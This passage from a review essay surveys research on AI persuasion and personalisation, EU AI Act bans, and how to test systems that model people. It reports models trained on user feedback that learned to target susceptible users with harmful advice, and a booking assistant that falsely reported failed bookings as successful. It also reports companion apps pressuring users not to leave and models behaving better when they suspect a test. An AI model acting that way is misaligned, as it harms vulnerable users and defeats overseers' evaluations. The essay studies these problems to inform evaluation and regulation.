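On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added about 2.3 points to the 8.3-point shift it achieved with basic instructions. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

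Studies of single written messages also disagree. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage from tailoring either. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than unmatched ones.

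Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who both worked on that last study, warned against treating the null result as proof that AI cannot make personalisation work. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one prompting method and expected later experiments to find some advantage.

### Why the findings differ

These findings may conflict less than they appear to. If personalisation has a small positive effect, a study with tens of thousands of people will detect it, while smaller studies will sometimes miss it and sometimes overestimate it by chance. The wide range in the debate experiment also includes small gains.

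The studies also personalized messages in different ways. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three strategies that often go by the same name: signalling that a message is meant for this person, telling people something about themselves, and choosing content that addresses whatever determines their behaviour. Knowing someone's age and party may be enough to signal that a message is meant for them, but it is a poor guide to what determines their behaviour. Matz and colleagues used personality, which may be a better guide to what appeals to someone. Some of their tests measured how persuasive people found a message rather than whether it changed their minds.

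Even without a profile, a model in a conversation can respond to what the person writes. If someone objects that basic income would be too expensive, the model can discuss the cost without knowing their age. An experiment that adds a profile therefore measures what the profile contributes beyond the conversation, which may be little even if responding to the individual matters a lot. None of these studies tested a chatbot that had to ignore what people said, so this explanation is a guess.

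Mistakes about the person could also cancel out the benefit of tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals did better in only one. As an invented example, if a good match added 2 points to an appeal's effect and a bad match removed 3, a system that matched correctly 60% of the time would gain nothing on average, and one that was right 80% of the time would gain 1 point. A more accurate person model would then make tailoring worthwhile, though the average gain could never exceed 2 points.

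Personalisation might instead work slowly, by making people feel close to a chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile based on a survey, and some had neither. How close people felt to the model, and how useful and competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Five days is too short to rule out a slower effect.

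### Covert readings of the body

A headset could give a chatbot information that people never type. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions held by 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these measurements in some conversations, at first without the participants' knowledge. They rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, including those after the researchers told participants about the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of the 47 with measurements and 12 of the 46 without.

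Wei and colleagues changed two things at once, so their result is weaker evidence than it looks that reading people's bodies helps to persuade them. When they gave the chatbot the measurements, they also told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It then asked questions in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% otherwise, so it may have seemed more convincing because it was more assertive. A better comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate and pupil size. If it persuaded people just as well, the person's own measurements would have contributed nothing.

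### Finding out what the listener wants

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which the persuader has to know the listener. The listener must choose one of three proposals, each of which affects three things the listener may like or dislike, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener starts out preferring C but is missing four facts. Learning two particular facts would make the listener choose A, but learning all four would make them choose B. To win, the persuader has to reveal those two facts and withhold the others, without lying.

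The persuader can see the listener's information and preferences in one version of the game, but has to ask about them in the other. The first listener was a simple program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and chose the proposal that best fit its preferences, given the information it had. When OpenAI's o1-preview could see both, it persuaded the program in 78% of games, compared with 22% for people. When o1-preview had to ask, it did no better than chance, while people succeeded in 29% of games.

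In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a 2025 model. Revealing facts at random would succeed in at most about 7.5% of games against the program. The researchers then replaced the program with people, some of whom played a person with assigned preferences while others used their own.

| Listener | What the persuader sees | o3 | Human persuaders |
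|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Listener's knowledge and wants | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Neither | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Listener's knowledge and wants | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Neither | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own preferences | Answers to a survey about their preferences | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own preferences | No survey answers | 43% | 37% |

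So o3 could persuade people without finding out what they knew or wanted. When it played against people whose assigned preferences it could not see, it asked what they knew or wanted only 0.4 times per game on average and instead revealed plenty of facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have convinced the program in only 2% of these games. People volunteered information, and they sometimes accepted the persuader's choice when it left them no worse off. The people with assigned preferences never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made, so o3 mostly did not win by harming them.

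The last two rows are the most direct evidence on whether knowing the person helps. Seeing the listener's survey answers more than doubled o3's success rate, a far larger gain than political profiles gave. This may be because o3 could tell from the answers which facts would matter to that listener, whereas a model with only a profile has to guess. But the two success rates come from only 18 and 23 games. The researchers had excluded more than half of the experiment's games because listeners' first choices did not fit their survey answers, and the difference was no longer significant under looser exclusion rules. When the researchers assigned listeners their preferences, seeing those preferences gave o3 no significant advantage.

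The game's other result, that o3 could not beat the program by asking questions, may also be out of date. In Ackerman's game, newer models that could reason in writing were almost perfect at working out who knew what.

### Singling out susceptible users

Modeling people can also help a system decide whom to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made the models more likely to give replies like those rated well and less likely to give replies like those rated badly.

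In one setting, simulated users tell a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use. In one version of the experiment, 98% of the users gave good ratings for sound advice, and 2% gave good ratings for encouragement to give in. The model learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to single them out even when the hints were about something else.

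If each thumbs-up counts as 1 and each thumbs-down as −1, a model that encouraged everyone would average −0.96, so training would quickly stop it. A model that gave everyone sound advice would average 0.96, and one that could tell the two groups apart would average 1. Here, modeling the person raises the harmful reply's average score, without making the reply more persuasive, because the model no longer loses points by sending it to people who would object.

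Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also tested a booking assistant that had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When they used another model to remove problematic conversations from its training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. The therapy model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A check of 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of including none of the susceptible ones.

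The study used only simulated users, whose descriptions contained unusually clear clues. It shows that feedback training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but not that any commercial chatbot does this. However, chatbots already form internal estimates of their users, which are the main requirement for such targeting.

### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports experiments that need hardly any model of the person. The researchers tested how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye.

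| App | Replies that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies used guilt to discourage the user from leaving, some hinted at a secret, and some described grabbing the user by the arm. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and including it lowers the figure to 31%. These rates come from the apps' replies to an artificial user in 2025, so real users may see different rates now.

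To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages when it wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Guilt and pretend physical restraint also kept people longer, but had a smaller effect.

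The hint of a secret kept people writing by making them curious, and most of the other tactics did so partly by making them angry. People did not stay because they expected to enjoy it. In a sample of people who kept writing after one of these replies, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. An extra minute or so does little harm, and the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so they may not have been in a hurry. The effect on someone who uses such an app every night could be larger or smaller.

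Everyone in a given condition received the same sentence, whatever their age, personality or mood. The chatbot only had to recognise that the person was about to leave, which is easy when people say so. Across three chatbots, between 12% and 23% of real conversations included a farewell. A system that could detect someone's intention to leave from a slower reply or a glance away could apply the same pressure to many of the people who leave without saying goodbye.

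### Do better person models protect people?

The first argument for better person models is that they would make chatbots more helpful with ordinary requests. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of someone asking for help with a tax return. They might want an adviser, help with the form or an explanation of how tax works. A chatbot that can tell which of these they want will give a better answer, and it could also leave out what they already know. A chatbot that misread people would be more likely to act on the wrong request, for instance by taking a complaint about a boss as a wish to resign.

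Person models might also help protect people from manipulation. An assistant that can infer other people's goals could notice that a caller is trying to frighten its user into making a payment, then warn the user or end the call. Some people expect person models to favour defenders, because recognising a hostile pattern should be easier than keeping up a deception and adapting it to the victim.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that asymmetry. The companion chatbot kept people talking with one fixed sentence, and o3 persuaded people without asking what they wanted. If manipulation often needs so little understanding, the attacker does not face the harder task. The defender has to avoid treating an honest salesperson as a fraud, and the simulations of suspicious bargainers showed how damaging that mistake can be. Warning people is not a full defence. *Warning people that they are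 being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to people's personalities, and the matched advertisements kept their advantage.

Street also describes the opposing worry, that a system that foresees how its words will affect someone can plant a false belief, or please the person now at the expense of what they want in the long run. The user may be unable to detect this, because a reply that leaves out one fact looks like any other. Williams and colleagues' experiment gives a more specific reason for concern. Exploiting people becomes easier when a system can find the few who will respond well to it and leave everyone else alone, because those who would complain never see the harmful reply.

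Users react badly to some manipulation. Participants in the eight-week experiment rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, and the companion apps' tactics made people more inclined to leave for good. But people reacted worst to needy or coercive messages, while messages that hinted at a secret kept them engaged longest. A company that measured both effects would have a reason to choose the subtler tactic.

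On balance, the evidence that knowing a person helps manipulators is stronger than the evidence that defenders have a natural advantage, though it comes mostly from simulations. The same model of a person can be used to manipulate or protect them, so much depends on whom the system works for.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some of these uses since 2 February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, but only if they distort behaviour in a way that is likely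 to cause significant harm. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher if the company is large.

The harm requirement excludes many cases. A companion app that keeps an adult chatting for another 80 seconds would probably not meet it, though one that keeps a lonely teenager up every night might. Gullibility is not a listed vulnerability, so a chatbot that singled out gullible users would more likely fall under the first ban. The European Commission's guidelines also address systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, the situation Williams and colleagues simulated.

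A third ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the exception narrowly, so an employer can't use it to monitor staff for general stress or burnout. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so a system that warns a tired lorry driver is legal. Schools may track where students look during an online exam to catch cheating, but they may not use the same cameras to infer whether students are anxious.

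The Commission reads this ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heart rates. Software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of their emails falls outside it. A factory robot that predicts which part a worker will reach for also falls outside it, because the ban covers inferring emotions, not intentions.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk, which brings further duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules while leaving these bans in place. A separate rule, due to apply from August 2026, requires anyone who uses an emotion-recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. A commercial headset that secretly sent its wearer's pulse to a chatbot to infer their mood would break that rule, even if the chatbot persuaded nobody.

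## How to evaluate a system that reads people

Two of the European bans apply only where significant harm is likely, so a regulator needs a way to find out whether a system that reads people helps or exploits them. Nearly all existing tests are meant to measure only how well a system reads people, and researchers disagree about whether they do that.

### Predictions, actions or mechanisms

Riemer and colleagues, who used rock-paper-scissors to separate literal from functional theory of mind, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken. Psychologists can test a person by asking what someone else will do, because they assume the person will act on the answer. Language models often don't, so a benchmark that only tests predictions can't show how a model will act.

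A test of predictions alone can also underrate how well a system acts. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 correctly predicted only 64% of the moves of an opponent that always made the same move, but it scored just 0.07 points per round less than perfect play would have.

Another experiment by Riemer and colleagues provides the best reply to their argument. They told Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to play, and it still fell 0.24 points per round short, nearly three times as far as their simple table-keeping program. The model had nothing left to infer about the opponent, so the shortfall must come from something else, such as trouble working out which move wins. A functional score therefore measures both how well a system reads the other player and how well it plans. It is the right score for deciding whether to let a system act, but to find out why a system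 fails, testers also need its predictions and its score when it is told the opponent's next move.

Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting the two abilities separately, which also keeps readers from assuming that a narrow gap between them means a system is good at both. In *DialToM*, Gemini 3 Pro had a narrow gap and did well at both, but Llama 3.1 8B had an even narrower gap on one set of conversations because it was close to chance at both.

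In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) ask whether a model should be judged on giving the same answers as people or on reaching them in the same way. They imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal looks in a mirror and shows that it recognises itself if it touches a red dot on its own forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself.

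Some researchers argue that theory of mind produces endlessly many behaviours, so no list of test questions can cover them all, and only the underlying computation determines what a system will do in untested cases. They favour benchmarks such as AGENT, in which a model might train on figures that save effort by crossing a bridge and then be tested on ones that do so by going through a hole in a wall. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Franke, 2026) compares mechanisms more directly and reports evidence that language models use shared mechanisms for theory of mind and for working out implied meanings, as people partly do.

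Arguably, nobody knows exactly what people compute when they read each other. Hu and colleagues list several rival accounts, including inverse planning and imagining oneself in the other person's place. A car also doesn't need to brake for the same reasons as a human driver, as long as it still brakes on an unfamiliar street. Hu and colleagues want scientific tests to exclude incidental difficulties, such as understanding what "transparent" means, but they allow a harsher standard for products that could hurt people. A car could hit someone because it misjudged either their beliefs or the transparency of a bus shelter.

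van der Meulen and colleagues criticise four assumptions that they often find in AI research: that theory of mind is a single module, that every social interaction needs an advanced form of it, that it works the same way in everyone, and that current systems already have it. Much of their case rests on how little people use it. If a colleague asks you to open a window, you may get up out of habit, and only wonder why they asked when you notice that they are sitting closer to it. Programs can also go a long way on habit. Maia, a chess program that learned from human games, predicts a player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options, without any explicit model of the player's thoughts.

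Some researchers conclude that systems should be tested in live social settings where something unexpected can happen, instead of with tests adapted from those written for children. But live settings lack the advantages of written tests. Researchers can't specify what a passer-by believes or repeat the same surprise exactly, and an unreliable system may hurt someone during the test. A sensible compromise is to begin with cheap, controlled tests and let only the systems that pass them near people.

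### Tests that need only recordings

An assistant in an online laptop shop might estimate whether a customer is unsure from their messages and how long they pause. If 70% of the customers in the test recordings were unsure, the assistant has to score above 70%, because always answering "unsure" would score that much. It should also beat a crude rule, such as counting everyone who pauses for ten seconds as unsure. If the developer says that it reads customers as well as a salesperson does, some salespeople should take the same test. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse when the popcorn bag is transparent, though researchers had assumed they would find that version easy.

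The testers next need cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, like the photographs of a man with his head towards one object and his eyes on another. These cases should include customers who paused because the page was loading slowly and customers who replied at once but were unsure. An assistant that relies on pauses will do worse than guessing on them. To distinguish this fault from ignorance, the testers can rerun the slow-page cases and tell the assistant that the page was slow. If it then answers correctly, it can use the information but didn't look for it.

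The test should then use new people and places. Testers should hold back whole customers and whole shops, because an assistant that has already observed a customer may recognise that person's habits. They should also keep some cases secret and test a fixed version of the model. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a developer adds each published failure to a model's training. They compare this to a calculator that stores the answer to every multiplication it gets wrong, so that its score keeps rising though it never learns to multiply.

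An accurate assistant can still be badly calibrated, meaning that it states too much or too little confidence, as one of the pedestrian predictors did. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, helps to detect this. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the customer was unsure, 0 if not), averaged over all customers, so a perfect score is zero.

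In this invented example, four of the five customers in group A are actually unsure, and one of the five in group B is.

| Assistant | Chance of "unsure", group A | Chance of "unsure", group B | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

For the cautious assistant, each of the eight customers it gets right adds 0.2² = 0.04, and each of the two it gets wrong adds 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 1.60, or 0.16 per customer. The overconfident assistant classifies the customers the same way, but its two mistakes add 0.98 each. If the shop's rule is that the assistant must ask the customer whenever it is less than 95% sure, the cautious assistant will always ask, while the overconfident one will never ask and will be wrong about one customer in five.

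The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell customers apart. If five of ten customers are unsure, an assistant that gives each one a 50% chance of being unsure is perfectly calibrated, but it can't identify which five they are. To measure calibration separately, testers should also group the forecasts by confidence and check how often the forecasts in each group come true, which takes hundreds of customers.

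The last test on recordings is for stability from one moment to the next. The pedestrian predictors were hard to rely on because their forecasts flickered, but an estimate that never changes is no better, because customers change their minds. Testers can measure both faults by counting how often the estimate reverses when nothing relevant has happened, and timing how long it takes to change after a customer says something like "actually, the battery is fine".

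Saxena and colleagues also recommend scoring this kind of tracking separately. On written questions about how a character's state of mind changes between scenes, with seven or eight options, Llama 3.1 8B answered 16% correctly, and 27% after seeing answered examples. An average over all types of question would hide this weakness.

### Taking the person model away

An assistant that passes all these tests might still not help customers. Testers can check this with an ablation, which means removing one part of the system, in this case the person model, and measuring how that affects customers.

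Evaluators should first check that knowing the customer could make a difference. For games, Riemer and colleagues suggest playing the best response to one opponent against a different opponent and measuring how much worse it does. In the shop, evaluators could give one customer the advice that would have been best for another. If every customer wants the same laptop, the swapped advice will work just as well, and removing the person model in an ablation will show no benefit from it, however good the model is.

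If the person model is a separate component, testers can replace its output with an estimate for the average customer. A third group of customers should get an assistant that receives the estimate for a different customer. The headset experiment lacked this control.

A language model has no separate component for reading people that testers can turn off, as one would expect from van der Meulen and colleagues' objection to modules. Testers can withhold the customer's history, tell the model to ignore individual differences, or edit its activations, but it may still infer a lot about the customer from the conversation. They therefore need to check that the intervention worked, for instance by testing whether the model's predictions about the customer are no more accurate than guessing from the base rate. *Belief Without Behavior* reports that telling 16 vision-language models how deeply to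 reason about a partner's beliefs made no reliable difference to their behavior. A tester who relied on that instruction to turn the reasoning off would have wrongly concluded that reasoning about the partner has no effect.

The closest existing experiment adds theory of mind instead of removing it. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B with up to four methods that raise scores on theory-of-mind benchmarks. Two were ways of instructing the model and two were kinds of fine-tuning. None produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, physics, programming or editing.

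In simulated counselling conversations, the best methods raised GPT-4o's overall score slightly, from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set and from 7.36 to 7.54 on another. But both kinds of fine-tuning lowered Llama's score for ethical conduct, by up to 0.40 points. Empathy scores mostly improved, so measuring only empathy would not have revealed this decline.

Gong and colleagues then had 100 people discuss a problem of their own, such as a job crisis, with several versions of a model and rank the replies without knowing which version wrote them. In the GPT-4o group, people ranked the unmodified model first 22% of the time and the most popular modified version first 29% of the time (chance would be 25%), but the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. These results are evidence against four particular methods, most of them designed for stories. They are weaker evidence about person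 models in general, because the unmodified GPT-4o already had whatever understanding of people it gained in training.

### One person model, two rewards

An ablation with a helpful assistant can't show what the same person model would do in a system that profits at the customer's expense. To test this, testers need to assign customers at random to four groups, which differ in whether the person model is on or off and whether the assistant is trained to improve the customer's outcome or the shop's profit.

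The numbers in the table are invented. "Customer's gain" is how much better off the average customer is than without any assistant. Each group has 1,000 customers.

| What the assistant is trained to improve | Person model | Customer's gain | Shop's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's outcome | Off | £20 | £30 |
| Customer's outcome | On | £50 | £32 |
| Shop's profit | Off | £5 | £40 |
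| Shop's profit | On | −£20 | £65 |

The benefit of the person model is the change between the first two rows, 50 − 20 = £30 per customer. Its capacity to exploit is the customer's loss between the last two rows, 5 − (−20) = £25. We need the profit column to interpret that loss. Here the shop gains £25 as the customer loses £25, which fits exploitation. If profit had stayed at £40, a more likely explanation would be that the assistant had misread customers and given them bad advice.

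In the rows with the person model off, customers are £15 worse off with the profit-seeking assistant, even though it knows nothing about them. Like the harm from the companion chatbot's fixed sentence at goodbye, this harm needs no person model, so reading people better or worse would not change it.

How releasing the person model affects customers on average depends on how many assistants work for them, so the £5 difference between benefit (£30) and capacity to exploit (£25) doesn't measure it. If a quarter of assistants work for the customer, the average effect is 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 25, a loss of about £11. Customers gain on average only if fewer than about 55% of assistants are profit-seeking.

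The difference is also much harder to measure than its two parts. With 1,000 customers in each group and a standard deviation of £200 in their gains, which is plausible for laptops, the margin of error is about £18 for the benefit and for the capacity to exploit, but about £25 for the difference. The experiment would establish that the person model can both help and harm customers, but not which effect is larger.

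An average can hide how harm is distributed. An average loss of £25 per customer could mean that everyone pays slightly too much, or that 50 out of every 1,000 customers lose £500 each and the rest lose nothing. The second pattern appeared in simulated training, when a chatbot learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice. Testers should publish the full distribution of gains and losses, and decide in advance which groups to examine, such as people who seem lonely or short of money.

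A benchmark score can't replace any of this. Like the two salespeople, both assistants with the person model on could score the same for reading customers, even though one leaves them £50 better off and the other £20 worse off. A more accurate person model might increase the first assistant's benefit to customers, the second's harm to them, or both, and the score would rise in each case.

### Who decides what is true, and who agrees to be tested

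The right source of ground truth depends on what the system is estimating. For beliefs, an experimenter can control what people know, for example by hiding the battery life from half of the customers. Only the customer can report being unsure, so testers should ask soon afterwards, before the customer sees the assistant's guess. Asking may create doubt, so testers should ask a random sample of customers and check whether they then buy differently from the rest.

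Observers are a second-best source, and their accuracy depends partly on whom they are observing. Research reviewed by van der Meulen and colleagues suggests that autistic and non-autistic people often misread each other but understand people like themselves better, and that people tend to read members of their own culture more accurately. If all the observers come from one group, the test may count their misreadings of everyone else as correct.

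An independent assessor should judge the customer's outcome, not the developer or the assistant. Customers can write down their needs and budget before they start, and the assessor can compare these with what they bought. A month later, the assessor can ask them whether the laptop does what they need. Satisfaction at the checkout is a poor measure because a skilful manipulator could also produce it.

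An ethics board approved Gong and colleagues' study. Participants gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time, and the researchers anonymised their data. Those safeguards are adequate for ranking replies to a problem, but the four-group experiment deliberately exposes some people to an assistant that works against them. Its testers should ask for separate permission to record people, to infer their states of mind from the recordings, and to try to influence them. For each permission, they should keep the exact wording, the time and any later withdrawal. A human should ask for these permissions, because the assistant is trained to persuade people.

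Participants don't need to know which assistant they have, provided they agree beforehand that it may be working for the shop. Afterwards, the testers should tell them which one they had, refund any losses, and let them withdraw their data, including whatever the system inferred from it. A camera in a street or an office also records people who never signed up. The testers should either remove these people from the recording before the system makes any estimates or ask for their consent too.

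### What developers and institutes already test

Google DeepMind (2025) added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for identifying severe risks from its models. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) says its tests of Gemini 3 Pro build on the evaluations that Akbulut and colleagues describe.

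Those evaluations involve people in the United States, Britain and India, and cover public policy, finance and health. They measure efficacy, meaning how much a model changes what people believe or do, and propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques. Some of the participants' decisions have real stakes. The evaluations provide considerably more information than a benchmark can, including much of what one would want to know about a profit-seeking assistant. But neither measure isolates the effect of the person model. To isolate it, the researchers could repeat the experiments, giving the model accurate information about the participant, information about somebody else, or none.

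Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute helped make this kind of comparison in the political persuasion study of nearly 77,000 people, where personal information added little. That study resembles the bottom half of the table, because the models always tried to persuade. The experiment in which a virtual robot inferred its partner's next task resembles the top half. The two used different tasks and measures of success, so we can't compare their results directly. That would require testing both rewards in a single experiment.

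### When the model may recognise the test

A language model might guess from an oddly tidy story or a mention of researchers that it is being tested, and behave better than it would in a real shop. The experiment on user awareness showed that models can respond differently depending on who is asking.

An assistant that exploits people even when it could suspect a test will probably do so elsewhere. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have suspected a test. Testers can run the same sessions with and without the signs of a test. If the assistant pressures 1% of customers when its instructions mention an evaluation and 6% when they don't, the 1% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. If the two figures match, the assistant may still have noticed some other sign present in both versions. Its written reasoning can't rule this out, because it can omit an influence on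 the answer, as it did in the user-awareness experiment.

Testers can get customers' consent without revealing the experiment to the assistant by keeping the consent form out of the model's input and running the experiment in the real shop, with real products and ordinary messages. After release, the shop can keep the person model switched off for a small, random share of consenting customers and publish how they fare compared with the rest.
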